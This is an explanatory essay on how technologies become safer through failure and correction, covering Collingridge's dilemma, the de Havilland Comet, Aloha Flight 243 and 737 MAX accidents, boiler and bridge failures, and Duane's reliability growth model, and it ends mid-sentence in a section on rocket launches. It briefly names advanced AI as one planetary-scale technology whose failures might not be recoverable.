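# Planetary-scale technologies and the limits of learning from failure

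## What is learning by failure and correction, and what does it need?

Learning by failure and correction means making something safer by trying it, seeing it fail, finding the cause, changing the design and trying again. Engineers have worked this way on boilers, bridges, aircraft and rockets, and governments do something similar when they amend a rule that has worked badly. The method works only if someone is left after the failure to make the correction. That may not be the case for a planetary-scale technology, meaning one whose failure could harm most of the world at once. The usual candidates are nuclear weapons, engineered organisms, deliberate interventions in the atmosphere and advanced AI.

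### One turn of the cycle

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse 1988), a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, describes how American fruit growers began spraying their trees with arsenic compounds in the 1870s. Beekeepers soon noticed damage to their bees. The growers were sceptical, but they paid attention because they needed bees to pollinate their crops. Entomologists then put a net over a tree with bees inside and sprayed it in the usual way, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling growers to wait until the trees had finished blossoming before spraying, and the growers quickly did so.

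This case includes all the steps. Ordinary spraying was the trial, and the dead bees were the failure. The netted tree provided the diagnosis, the later spraying date was the change, and the next season was the new trial. The correction changed only how people used the chemical, so "design" here has to include the instructions and habits around an object as well as the object.

Modern engineers follow the same loop more formally. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015), a report on military equipment by the American scientific advisory body, defines reliability growth as the improvement that comes from discovering, analysing and correcting the ways a system fails. It describes the Defense Department's traditional routine, called "test, analyze, and fix". Engineers test the whole system, trace each failure to its root cause, and change the hardware, software, manufacturing or operating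 procedures. Then they test again to confirm that the old fault is gone, or at least milder, and that the repair has not introduced a new one.

*Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs* (Clark, 1980), a historical essay on how societies handle risk, reduces the rule for learning by failure to recognising mistakes, learning from them and acting differently afterwards. A footnote adds that repeating one mistake is more foolish than making many.

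### What the cycle needs

Morone and Woodhouse argue that trial and error works well only when the effects of an error are bearable and intelligible feedback (information that reveals the error) arrives fairly promptly. Both conditions are matters of degree. Together with the other cases Morone and Woodhouse discuss, they yield five more specific requirements: the learners must survive, they must notice the failure in time, they must be able to trace its cause, the lesson must apply to the next trial, and somebody must still be able to change the design.

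An orchard grower who lost a season's pollination had a poor harvest, but nobody's survival was at risk and the trees were still there the following spring. In harder cases, people need to survive and to have the records, money and working institutions to act on what they have learned.

Noticing in time was much harder, even with the same chemical and the same growers. People worried about arsenic in the soil almost from the start. A few early tests rightly raised concern, but more reassuring ones got more publicity, and the sprayed crops were visibly better. Morone and Woodhouse report that by the 1920s some orchard soils held as much as 600 parts per million of arsenic, over forty times the natural level, and young trees were difficult to keep alive. The growers learned about the bees in about twenty years and about the soil in roughly fifty. "In time" means before the harm outgrows anyone's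 ability to repair it, so the deadline differs for each hazard.

Learning from failure also requires identifying the cause. Farmers complained repeatedly that sprays were sickening and killing livestock, but the incidents that people investigated appear to have come from careless use or mislabelling. Changing how growers normally sprayed would have corrected the wrong thing. The netted tree was good evidence because the entomologists knew exactly which bees had been exposed to the spray. Often no such test is available. If a police force puts more officers on the subway and crime falls, the cause may be the officers, the economy or the weather.

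Orchards are also much alike, so a lesson from one tree applied to thousands, whereas American nuclear reactors in the 1980s varied widely. Several vendors had sold several generations of two different types to several dozen utilities, and had partly customised them for each site. Morone and Woodhouse think that a flaw found in a ten-year-old reactor would probably apply to the few others of its generation, less probably to the same maker's other generations, and hardly ever to another type. Each utility therefore had to do much of its learning alone. Morone and Woodhouse consider France's far more standardised system close to the ideal.

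Finally, somebody has to be able to make the change. Moving a spraying date was easy, but Clark describes a harder case, the spruce budworm. This insect naturally erupts every thirty years or more and kills much of the older conifer forest. In the 1950s foresters in New Brunswick sprayed to stop an outbreak, which preserved the old forest that sets off outbreaks. By the time Clark wrote, budworms had spread through the whole province, and only continuous, expensive spraying was preventing an epidemic. Analysts understood the mistake quite well by then but still could not find a painless way to correct it.

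### Three things called a trial

A trial, in the broad sense, is any use of a technology from which people can learn its faults. It can be as small as a prototype test, like the tree under the net, or as large as a whole deployment, such as arsenic spraying across a continent or all the world's cars taken together. One unit in service is also a trial, such as a single orchard over a season or a single aircraft carrying passengers.

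Some faults appear only when a technology is used at the largest scale. In 1974 two scientists reported that fluorocarbons, the gases then used to drive aerosol sprays, might deplete the ozone in the upper atmosphere that filters out part of the sun's ultraviolet light. Testing individual spray cans would not have revealed this, because each can could work perfectly while the total gas released caused harm. Even after millions of units have worked as intended, the first trial of the whole deployment may therefore still be under way.

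Societies have some choice about how much they learn from testing a technology and how much from using it. Clark compares the regulation of medicines in the United States, which relied on intensive testing before sale, with that in Britain, which released drugs sooner and monitored patients afterwards. Long testing keeps a drug from people who need it, while short testing leaves patients to discover the side effects. The memory of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, influenced the whole debate. The comparisons available around 1980 mostly favoured the British practice, though Clark calls none of them definitive. For military equipment, the National Academies stress cost. Reports from the field help engineers improve a design, but redesign after development is much less cost-efficient than catching the same fault earlier.

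### Global and irreversible

A harm is global if it spreads across the world, and irreversible if no one can undo it. People often confuse the two. A harm with only one of these properties still leaves some room to learn.

A poisoned aquifer can take centuries to regenerate, so the damage is irreversible for practical purposes, but it is local. The town above it loses its water, while other towns can find out why and store their waste differently. Ozone depletion affects the whole planet, but sunlight keeps producing new ozone, so the layer can recover over some decades once people stop releasing the chemicals that destroy it. That recovery gives people another attempt on the same planet, even though there is no unaffected one where they could apply the lesson.

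Irreversibility also comes in degrees. In the mildest cases, the damage can be repaired at a high cost. In 1975 workers at a chemical plant in Hopewell, Virginia, turned out to have brain and liver disorders from the pesticide kepone, and investigators found that the plant had been discharging dangerous waste into the James River for three years. The authorities closed the river to commercial fishing for several years, and the owner, Allied Chemical, paid a $5 million fine and $8 million for environmental research. Damage to aquifers is harder to reverse, because they recover too slowly to help anyone now alive. Badly stored radioactive waste can endanger people for thousands of years, longer than any institution is likely to keep watch over it, and the extinction of a species is permanent.

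An irrecoverable failure leaves nobody able to correct the mistake and try again. Whether a failure is irrecoverable depends more on whether anyone can still learn from it than on the extent of the damage. Even the extinction of a species normally leaves people who can learn from it. A one-shot problem is a task in which the first serious failure would end the chance to try again.

### Four obstacles

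Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They had reason to expect one, because environmental hazards have four features that make trial and error a poor way to manage them.

Trials of planetary-scale technologies can cover very large areas, sometimes the entire globe, so an error may expose up to billions of people to harm before anyone detects it. The effects may be partly or wholly irreversible. Feedback may also take decades. Persuasive evidence that the insecticide DDT was harmful took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and the evidence on lead and asbestos took longer. Damage builds up in the meantime, and a correction tends to achieve less the later it is made.

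The last obstacle is the number of potential hazards. American industry was using more than sixty thousand chemicals when they wrote, and researchers had adequately tested only about two thousand for whether they cause cancer. Ranking the hazards so that regulators can address the worst first requires information that nobody has yet collected, and collecting it could itself overwhelm the regulators.

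These obstacles did less damage in practice than Morone and Woodhouse had expected. With pesticides, the long delays slowed learning but did not prevent it. Regulators also combined trial and error with other precautions, which Morone and Woodhouse sort into five strategies.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Most of the literature on the requirement that somebody can still change the design goes back to David Collingridge, a British scholar who published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. His "dilemma of control" is that while a technology is still easy to change, people know too little about its harm to justify restricting it. By the time they know enough, he wrote in the book, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

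Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 manufacturers could have changed the car's design easily, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the harms were plain, but change was very hard. Collingridge called the reason entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first one, so changing it means changing many things at once. Parson adds in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that change is also hard politically, because a successful technology gathers people with an interest in keeping it as it is.

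Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover mistakes quickly and cheaply and repair the damage at little expense. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, among others. Using many small units instead of a few big ones leaves more options open but loses some economies of scale.

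Croy objects that this advice depends on the forecasting it was meant to replace. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. In 1908 no one had the foresight or the instruments to monitor cars for air pollution. But Croy also thinks that complete ignorance is uncommon. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to predict than those of the car in 1908, and with many technologies people can know something about the consequences before it is too late to act.

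Parson reaches a similar view from the record of environmental regulation. New machines often do harm in familiar ways, such as through smoke from combustion or a known toxic waste, which regulators can recognise even when the machine is unfamiliar. But regulators still tend to act late. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Parson counts this pattern as a success only if the natural systems absorbing the damage do not collapse suddenly or irreversibly before the controls take effect.

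## How did aviation and other engineering fields become safer by failing?

Commercial aviation is the clearest example of success in learning from failure. Flying was dangerous in the 1920s and is now extremely safe. Much of the improvement came about because investigators found out why aircraft had crashed, and manufacturers, airlines and regulators acted on the findings. Boilers and bridges became safer in a similar way, though engineers sometimes forgot a lesson and had to learn it again.

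### Gliders and a wind tunnel

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, had made about two thousand glides when his glider stalled and fell in August 1896. He died the next day. Wilbur and Orville Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, read about the accident and concluded that the main unsolved problem was how to control an aircraft in flight. To survive their own mistakes, they flew their first gliders low over soft sand at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, and often as kites with nobody aboard.

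The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated from Lilienthal's published figures. Building and flying another would have taken most of a year, so that autumn they made a small wind tunnel out of a wooden box and a fan and tested some two hundred miniature wings in about two months. The glider they designed from the results flew well in 1902, except that it sometimes slipped sideways in a turn and hit the sand. They traced the problem to the fixed tail, made it movable, and made their first powered flight in December 1903. The wind tunnel let them make most of their mistakes on miniature wings, but they discovered the fault in the tail only by flying.

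Aircraft soon flew high enough for mistakes to be fatal. In September 1908 a propeller split while Orville Wright was demonstrating an aircraft to the US Army. The damaged blade struck a wire that supported the tail, and the aircraft dived into the ground. Orville broke a leg and several ribs. His passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, became the first person to die in a powered aeroplane crash. The Wright brothers identified the split propeller as the cause and brought an improved aircraft back to the Army the next summer. Deaths remained common for years. More than thirty pilots died flying the American government's airmail between 1918 and 1927.

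### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner, began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. At that height, the air pressure inside the cabin had to be much higher than the pressure outside, and the difference was about 50 per cent greater than on other aircraft. The cabin stretched slightly during each flight and relaxed on landing. Repeating a load many times can cause what engineers call fatigue, in which metal cracks under a load it would easily bear once.

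De Havilland knew that it was going beyond anyone's experience and tested harder than the rules required. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), British rules required a proof test at one and a third times the normal working pressure, and de Havilland tested sections of the cabin to twice the working pressure. The company, the regulators and other experts believed that a cabin strong enough to pass such a test would not fail from fatigue in service. In 1953, when regulators had begun to doubt this, de Havilland repeatedly pressurised the front section it had already tested. The section withstood about 18,000 cycles, including some earlier ones, before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. The margin looked ample, because the company expected an aircraft to make about 10,000 flights in its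 life and no Comet had yet made many more than 800.

Three Comets broke up in the air within a year. The first flew into a violent storm near Calcutta on 2 May 1953, killing all 43 people on board, and an Indian court blamed the storm. On 10 January 1954, a second Comet left Rome for London in good weather and fell into the sea off Elba with 35 people aboard. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation, stopped its Comet flights while a committee of engineers worked through everything that might have gone wrong. They thought fire was the most likely cause. They considered fatigue mainly in the wings, because the 18,000 cycles seemed to rule it out in the cabin.

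Engineers then modified the whole fleet. Lord Brabazon, who chaired the board advising the government on whether aircraft were fit to fly, wrote that the changes would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". A second advisory board acknowledged that nobody had found the cause of the Elba crash but still recommended a return to normal service. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third Comet, flying from Rome to Cairo, crashed into the sea near Naples, killing all 21 people aboard.

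The government then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness and asked the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough to investigate. Both aircraft had broken up near the top of the climb, and the modifications made after Elba had addressed many of the other suspected causes. The establishment's director, Arnold Hall, therefore decided to test an entire cabin for fatigue. His staff built a steel water tank around the fuselage of G-ALYU, a Comet that had been in airline service. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* describes the wings sticking out through the sides of the tank, with rubber packing to keep the water in.

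The engineers filled the tank and the cabin with water, then pumped more water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of one flight after another. A cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb, destroying the evidence of where the break began. Water hardly compresses, so the water-filled cabin split mildly enough for the engineers to repair it and test it again.

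G-ALYU had made 1,230 pressurised flights before it went into the tank. It failed after the equivalent of another 1,830, or 3,060 in all, from a crack that started near the corner of a window. Discolouration from algae in the water showed that the crack had been there for several cycles before it suddenly spread. Engineers attached gauges near similar corners and estimated a stress of about 43,000 pounds per square inch at the edge of the metal. The alloy would break at about 65,000. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that figure was an average over an area two or three inches wide, so it did not show the much higher stress at the edge.

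The Elba aircraft had made only 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples one only 900. Farnborough's engineers were not surprised that these figures were so far below the 3,060 flights in the tank test. Structures built from the same drawings differ slightly, and under high stress the longest-lived may last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived. The test also left out some causes of fatigue, such as engine vibration, so its 3,060 flights might equal about 2,500 in service. One witness, the chief technical officer of Brabazon's board, still thought it unlikely that two aircraft would fail at around 1,000 flights if 3,000 was a typical life, but he could suggest no other cause.

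The wreckage established the cause of the Elba crash. The Royal Navy searched the seabed with television cameras, which nobody had used for this purpose before, and recovered about 70 per cent of the aircraft's structure. Engineers at Farnborough dropped wooden models of the Comet that broke up the way they suspected the aircraft had, and compared where the pieces landed with where the real wreckage was found. They then asked for a search further back along the flight path. An Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of the cabin roof containing two small windows for radio aerials. A bolt hole near the corner of one window showed signs of fatigue. Scratches and paint on the wing showed that pieces of the cabin had struck it while the wing was still intact, so the cabin had burst first.

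De Havilland's fatigue test was misleading because the test section lasted far longer than the aircraft that passengers were flying. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, attributes most of the difference to an extra strength test that the company had earlier run on the same section for safety's sake. Doubling the working pressure in that test had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, which reduced the stress there when the pressure returned to normal. The court of inquiry accepted this as at least part of the explanation. It also noted that the stiff wall closing off the end of the test section was close enough to the windows to have altered the stresses around them.

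De Havilland thickened the cabin skin and redesigned the windows. Regulators began to require fatigue tests on whole cabins and wanted at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. From 1956, British rules required the fatigue tests to use a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests. Comets did not return to airline service until 1958. By then Boeing and other manufacturers were designing jets to be "fail-safe". Their engineers accepted that parts would crack and provided other parts to take the load.

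The court blamed nobody for the design or for the decision to resume flights. Airlines did not normally ground a whole type after one unexplained accident, and the experts had dealt with every danger they could think of. That is fair to the people involved, but the engineers changed dozens of things after Elba and missed the one that mattered, which shows how weak a correction is without a diagnosis. The diagnosis also depended partly on luck. The Elba wreckage lay under 70 to 100 fathoms of water, but the Naples wreckage lay under more than 500, beyond the reach of salvage. Hansard (1955), the record of debates in the British Parliament, records the minister telling the Commons that the court could give no positive answer about Naples. If both aircraft had come down in deep water, Hall's team would have had almost nothing to check the tank result against.

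### From one crash to every aircraft

The Comet losses also helped produce the flight recorder. David Warren, an Australian chemist who took part in his country's technical discussions of the crashes, realised how much investigators could have learned from a recording of the crew's last minutes. He built a prototype in the late 1950s, and over the following decade regulators in several countries began requiring recorders on airliners. Modern recorders store cockpit sound and readings from many instruments in a case that can survive a crash and a fire.

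A country can learn from a crash elsewhere only if it can take part in the investigation or read the results. Under an annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative. The investigators work to prevent another accident and leave blame to the courts, partly so that witnesses will talk to them. They must publish a final report, within a year if possible.

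The lesson then has to reach every aircraft of the same type. The regulator in the country that approved the design can issue an airworthiness directive, a legal order to inspect, repair or ground aircraft by a set date. Regulators elsewhere normally adopt it, so a crash in Indonesia may lead an airline in Peru to replace a part within weeks. This works because thousands of airliners are nearly identical, unlike the American reactors of the 1980s.

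Some of the best lessons come from near misses, events that could have become accidents but did not. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 the United States opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes in confidence. NASA runs it because crews might not confide in a regulator that can take away their licences. People who promptly report an unintentional violation usually face no penalty.

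Near misses matter more as accidents become rare. In *Book Review*, a discussion of Carl Macrae's study of airline safety investigators, the sociologist John Downer (2017) points out that a very safe airline has too few accidents of its own to learn from. But near misses are harder to recognise than accidents. Anybody could see the danger when a Boeing 747 cleared a hotel near Heathrow by a few feet in fog in 1989, but a controller who almost confuses two call signs may never notice the mistake and so never report it.

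Governments do not always meet their obligations either. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that governments had completed only 63 per cent of accident investigation reports from 2019 to 2023 as the Chicago Convention requires. The share was 81 per cent in Russia and its neighbours in the Commonwealth of Independent States and 19 per cent in Africa. When a report is missing or years late, other airlines may go on flying with the same fault.

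### How much safer flying has become

In 1929, according to Downer, commercial aircraft had 51 fatal accidents, or about one for every million miles flown. Modern statistics usually count accidents per flight, because most accidents happen near take-off or landing, so a long flight is not much more dangerous than a short one. If flights in 1929 averaged 200 miles, which is a guess, there was one fatal accident for every 5,000 flights, or 200 per million.

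| Period | Fatal accidents per million flights | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | about 200, assuming 200-mile flights | Downer |
| 2012–2016 | 0.29 | IATA |
| 2021–2025 | 0.18 | IATA |

On these figures, a flight today is roughly a thousand times less likely to end in a fatal accident than one in 1929. A different assumption about flight length would change that multiple by perhaps a factor of two or three, which is small by comparison. In 2024, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated a passenger's risk of dying each time they boarded an aircraft, which also depends on how many people die in each accident. That risk also fell, from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

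Fatal airline accidents are now so rare that a single year's figures don't mean much. IATA counted eight in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 0.21 per million, up from seven accidents in 2024. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, includes only scheduled flights. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, on ICAO's news site Uniting Aviation, reported a fall from ten fatal accidents to four, or from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. Yet deaths on ICAO's count rose from 296 to 387. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, attributes 260 of those deaths to the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 after takeoff from Ahmedabad in June 2025. Investigators were still working on the case in the summer of 2026.

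### Downer's argument about jetliners

This record is usually explained by how well engineers now test and calculate, and by regulators checking their work. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) argues that this cannot fully explain it, because tests and models always simplify the world, and what they leave out may contain an error that nobody can detect in advance. By that reasoning, nobody should be able to build machines as reliable as the jetliners that people have built.

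Downer argues in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that engineers become more likely to overlook something important as they try to make a system more reliable, because they have to anticipate stranger conditions. For a system to fail no more than once in 10,000 hours, they need to understand everything likely to happen to it in that time, including unusual weather, odd combinations of software inputs and slow changes in the materials. To reach one failure in 100,000 hours, they need to understand events that are ten times rarer. Downer estimates that the critical systems of jetliners fail less than once in a billion hours. One aircraft would have to fly nonstop for more than 100,000 years to accumulate that much experience, which is far more than any test programme provides.

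Downer argues that aviation became safer because manufacturers kept building much the same kind of aircraft for decades and used its failures to find what their tests had missed. The slow pace of change was essential, because a lesson about an old design may not apply to a new one. Manufacturers put off or gave up new materials and layouts that promised large commercial advantages. They also paid for long investigations and accepted findings that they were at fault. Regulators could encourage these habits but never fully enforce them, because somebody always had to judge, for example, whether a change was a light modification or a new design.

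If this is right, the safety record of jetliners offers little reassurance about reactors or deep-sea drilling platforms. Their builders can copy aviation's tests and paperwork, but they lack its long history of failures in a nearly constant design.

The claim about tests is hard to fault, and the Comet illustrates it well. The historical claim is harder to check, because nobody can rerun aviation history with designs that changed faster. Some innovations clearly made flying safer. Jet engines are more reliable than the piston engines they replaced, and since the 1970s airliners have carried a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, acknowledges that Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, counted exotic new materials among the reasons modern aircraft are safe. One possible reply is that manufacturers introduced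 most such innovations gradually, into aircraft they otherwise understood. Downer notes that they were slow to replace aluminium with composites because they would have lost decades of knowledge about how sheet metal ages. The jet engine fits this reply less well, since it reached passengers in the Comet, which also had a new kind of cabin.

### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Even experts on aluminium could be surprised by it. On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when an eighteen-foot length of its cabin roof tore away. The wind swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft, and 65 other people were injured. The pilots managed to land.

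Boeing had designed the 737 to be fail-safe, with its skin divided into ten-inch panels by metal straps. A crack was supposed to turn when it reached a strap and let one small flap open, which would release the pressure gently and alert everyone. Downer recounts that Boeing's engineers tested this by driving two fifteen-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, to imitate pieces of a broken engine. The skin flapped open as intended. They also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the planned number of flights, and saw no major cracks.

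Unlike the aircraft in the laboratory, the one in Hawaii dated from 1969 and had spent years making short flights in warm, salty air. Poor bonding between the layers of its skin had let in salt water, which corroded the metal, pushed the layers apart and strained the rivets. Tiny cracks then formed at one rivet hole after another. Boeing and the airlines knew about such cracks but expected them to grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them. On Flight 243, a row of them joined at once into a crack too long for the straps to stop.

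Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", and in his later work a "rational accident", because it resulted from a reasonable belief that turned out to be false. He contrasts it with Perrow's "normal accidents", in which several trivial faults happen to combine in a complicated system. Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, which involved a blocked filter, closed valves and a warning light hidden behind a tag. That coincidence will probably never happen again, and it taught engineers almost nothing new about valves. A false belief about metal, however, affects every aircraft whose design relies on it. Downer thinks that if Flight 243 had disappeared over the ocean, other 737s would have failed in the same way. Epistemic accidents are the most likely to recur, but engineers also learn the most from them.

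Downer probably goes too far in calling the accident unforeseeable. The industry already knew that the bonding on early 737s was defective. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, criticised Aloha for its maintenance and the FAA for ordering inspections in 1987 of only some of the joints that Boeing wanted airlines to inspect. Better inspections might well have caught the cracks. The surprise was how quickly so many small cracks could become a large one, which the laboratory tests had not shown.

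Afterwards the industry relied more on damage tolerance, in which engineers assume that an aircraft already has cracks, work out how fast they will grow and schedule inspections to find them in time. This has not prevented every failure. In 2011 a hole about five feet long opened in the roof of a Southwest Airlines 737 because of a fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture. But the hole did not spread, and the crew landed safely.

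### The 737 MAX

Keeping to a familiar design can also become a way to avoid scrutiny. Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967, and Boeing wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly it with little extra training. The MAX's engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS.

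This happened on 29 October 2018 to a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people aboard died. Divers recovered the flight data recorder within days, and Boeing and the FAA soon suspected MCAS. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for cutting off the motor that moves the tail, while Boeing worked on new software. In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it stayed in service. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, and 157 people died. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, and American airlines did not carry passengers on it again until the end of 2020.

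The Comet fleet had also returned to the air between two crashes, but in March 1954 nobody knew why the first aircraft had broken up. In early 2019 Boeing and the FAA had a good idea of the cause and let passengers fly before the repair was finished. Investigators had worked quickly from the recorder data, and the delay was in completing the repair.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The seats next to it happened to be empty, and nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel during a repair and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. Downer, writing when only preliminary reports were available, found such a simple mistake more worrying than an obscure flaw would have been. Ordinary rules and inspections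 should catch a missing bolt, without the extra work needed to limit failures to one in a billion hours. Downer thought the mistake suggested that Boeing's managers had become less willing to make expensive choices with no visible benefit for years.

Three events are a small sample, as Downer concedes, and IATA's five-year accident rate is still lower than it was a decade ago. But that rate depends heavily on aircraft designed and built long ago, so carelessness today could take many years to affect it.

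### Boilers and bridges

Steam boilers became safer in the same way, but earlier and much more slowly. Boilers on American steamboats burst often in the first half of the nineteenth century, and some people blamed explosive gases rather than ordinary steam pressure and weak metal. In the 1830s the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to test the theories, which it did partly by bursting boilers on purpose. Congress passed a weak safety law for steamboats in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852.

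Neither law covered factories. In March 1905 a boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Massachusetts introduced boiler rules over the next few years, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers first published a model code in 1915, which other states and cities gradually adopted. Engineers had understood the main causes of explosions for decades, but there had been no authority that could make every owner apply that knowledge.

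Bridge engineers once forgot a lesson they had learned from earlier failures. Several suspension bridges failed in the wind in the nineteenth century, including a record-breaking span at Wheeling, in what is now West Virginia, in 1854. Designers responded by making decks heavier and stiffer. By the 1930s, better methods of calculation allowed longer and thinner decks, and engineers thought of wind mainly as a steady push from the side. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 with the third-longest span in the world and a very shallow, flexible deck. On 7 November, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, the deck began to twist and then broke apart, killing a dog but no people. Engineers tested models in a wind tunnel before building the replacement, which opened in 1950.

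Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, in *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977), placed the Tacoma Narrows collapse in a series with the failures of the Dee Bridge in England in 1847, the Tay Bridge in Scotland in 1879 and the Quebec Bridge in 1907. Each time, designers had started cautiously with a new kind of bridge. Success encouraged them to make it longer or lighter, until an effect that had been negligible in earlier bridges became large enough to bring one down. The failures were about thirty years apart, and several steel box-girder bridges collapsed around 1970, which fit the pattern. Sibly and Walker suspected a communication gap between generations, with younger engineers inheriting a design without the doubts of the people who first used it.

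Five cases chosen from many more collapses are weak evidence for a thirty-year cycle. The explanation that success makes designers bolder is more persuasive, and it complicates Downer's account of aviation. A long series of modest changes to a trusted design can take engineers as far beyond their experience as one radical change, with less warning. The 737 MAX is arguably an example.

### Who paid for the lessons

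Lilienthal and the Wrights risked mainly their own lives. So did the crews at Farnborough who, Time reported, repeatedly flew another Comet to try to reproduce the stresses that had destroyed the first. Airline passengers had not agreed to take such risks. The 56 people who died off Elba and Naples and the 346 who died in the two MAX crashes were travelling or working on aircraft that the authorities had declared safe. The workers in Brockton had little say over the boiler in their factory.

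The benefits went mostly to other people. De Havilland lost its lead while the Comet was out of service, and its competitors drew on Farnborough's findings to build their own jets. Passengers everywhere have since flown in safer cabins, but they have not shared equally in the improvement. From 2021 to 2025, IATA recorded 9.37 accidents, fatal or not, per million flights by African airlines, compared with 0.18 for North Asian airlines.

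## How much can be learned from a failure, and how much from a success?

Engineers usually learn more from a failure than from a success, because a failure shows them a particular fault to repair. As they repair the common faults, the ones that remain are rarer and take longer to find. A run of successes is evidence of safety, but weaker than people tend to expect, and it can make them careless.

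### Duane's model of reliability growth

J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, published a simple model of this slowdown in 1964. He had compared test records for several kinds of machine, including aircraft generators and a jet engine. For each one he worked out the cumulative failure rate, which is the number of failures so far divided by the hours of testing so far. The rates all fell in much the same way:

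cumulative failure rate = K × T⁻ᵅ

Here T is the total testing time, K sets the starting level and α (alpha) measures how fast the design improves. If α is zero, the engineers are not making the machine more reliable.

Suppose α is 0.4 and a machine fails 20 times in its first 1,000 hours of testing. By 10,000 hours, the cumulative failure rate is multiplied by 10 to the power of −0.4, or about 0.4, so it falls from 20 failures per 1,000 hours to about 8. The machine's current rate is lower, because the cumulative rate includes the early failures. In Duane's model, the current rate is (1 − α) times the cumulative one, or just under 5 failures per 1,000 hours.

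Cutting the rate by another 60 per cent takes another tenfold increase in testing. Reducing the original rate to a tenth takes about 316 times as much testing, and reducing it to a thousandth takes about 32 million times as much.

Software follows a similar pattern. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the program was expected to run another 289 units on average before failing again. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054. With nearly twelve times as much testing, the program had become less than four times as reliable, which corresponds to an α of about 0.52.

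One explanation for the diminishing returns from repairing software is that faults differ in how often they cause trouble. The frequent ones appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large computer systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, which most reliability growth models leave out. Running the program for a long time afterwards seems to be the only way to become confident in a repair.

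The value of α depends on how thoroughly engineers trace and remove the causes of failures. A team that only replaces broken parts will see almost no reliability growth. Duane's curve describes a design under steady improvement, but a major redesign can push the failure rate back up.

### What launch organisations learned

Rocket launches are useful for comparing learning from failure with learning from success because failures are fairly common, hard to hide and easy to tell from successes. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied the organisations that launch rockets into orbit. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures, according to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary of their work in strategy+business. They used a statistical model, logistic regression, to relate the chance of a launch failing to the organisation's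 earlier successes and failures.

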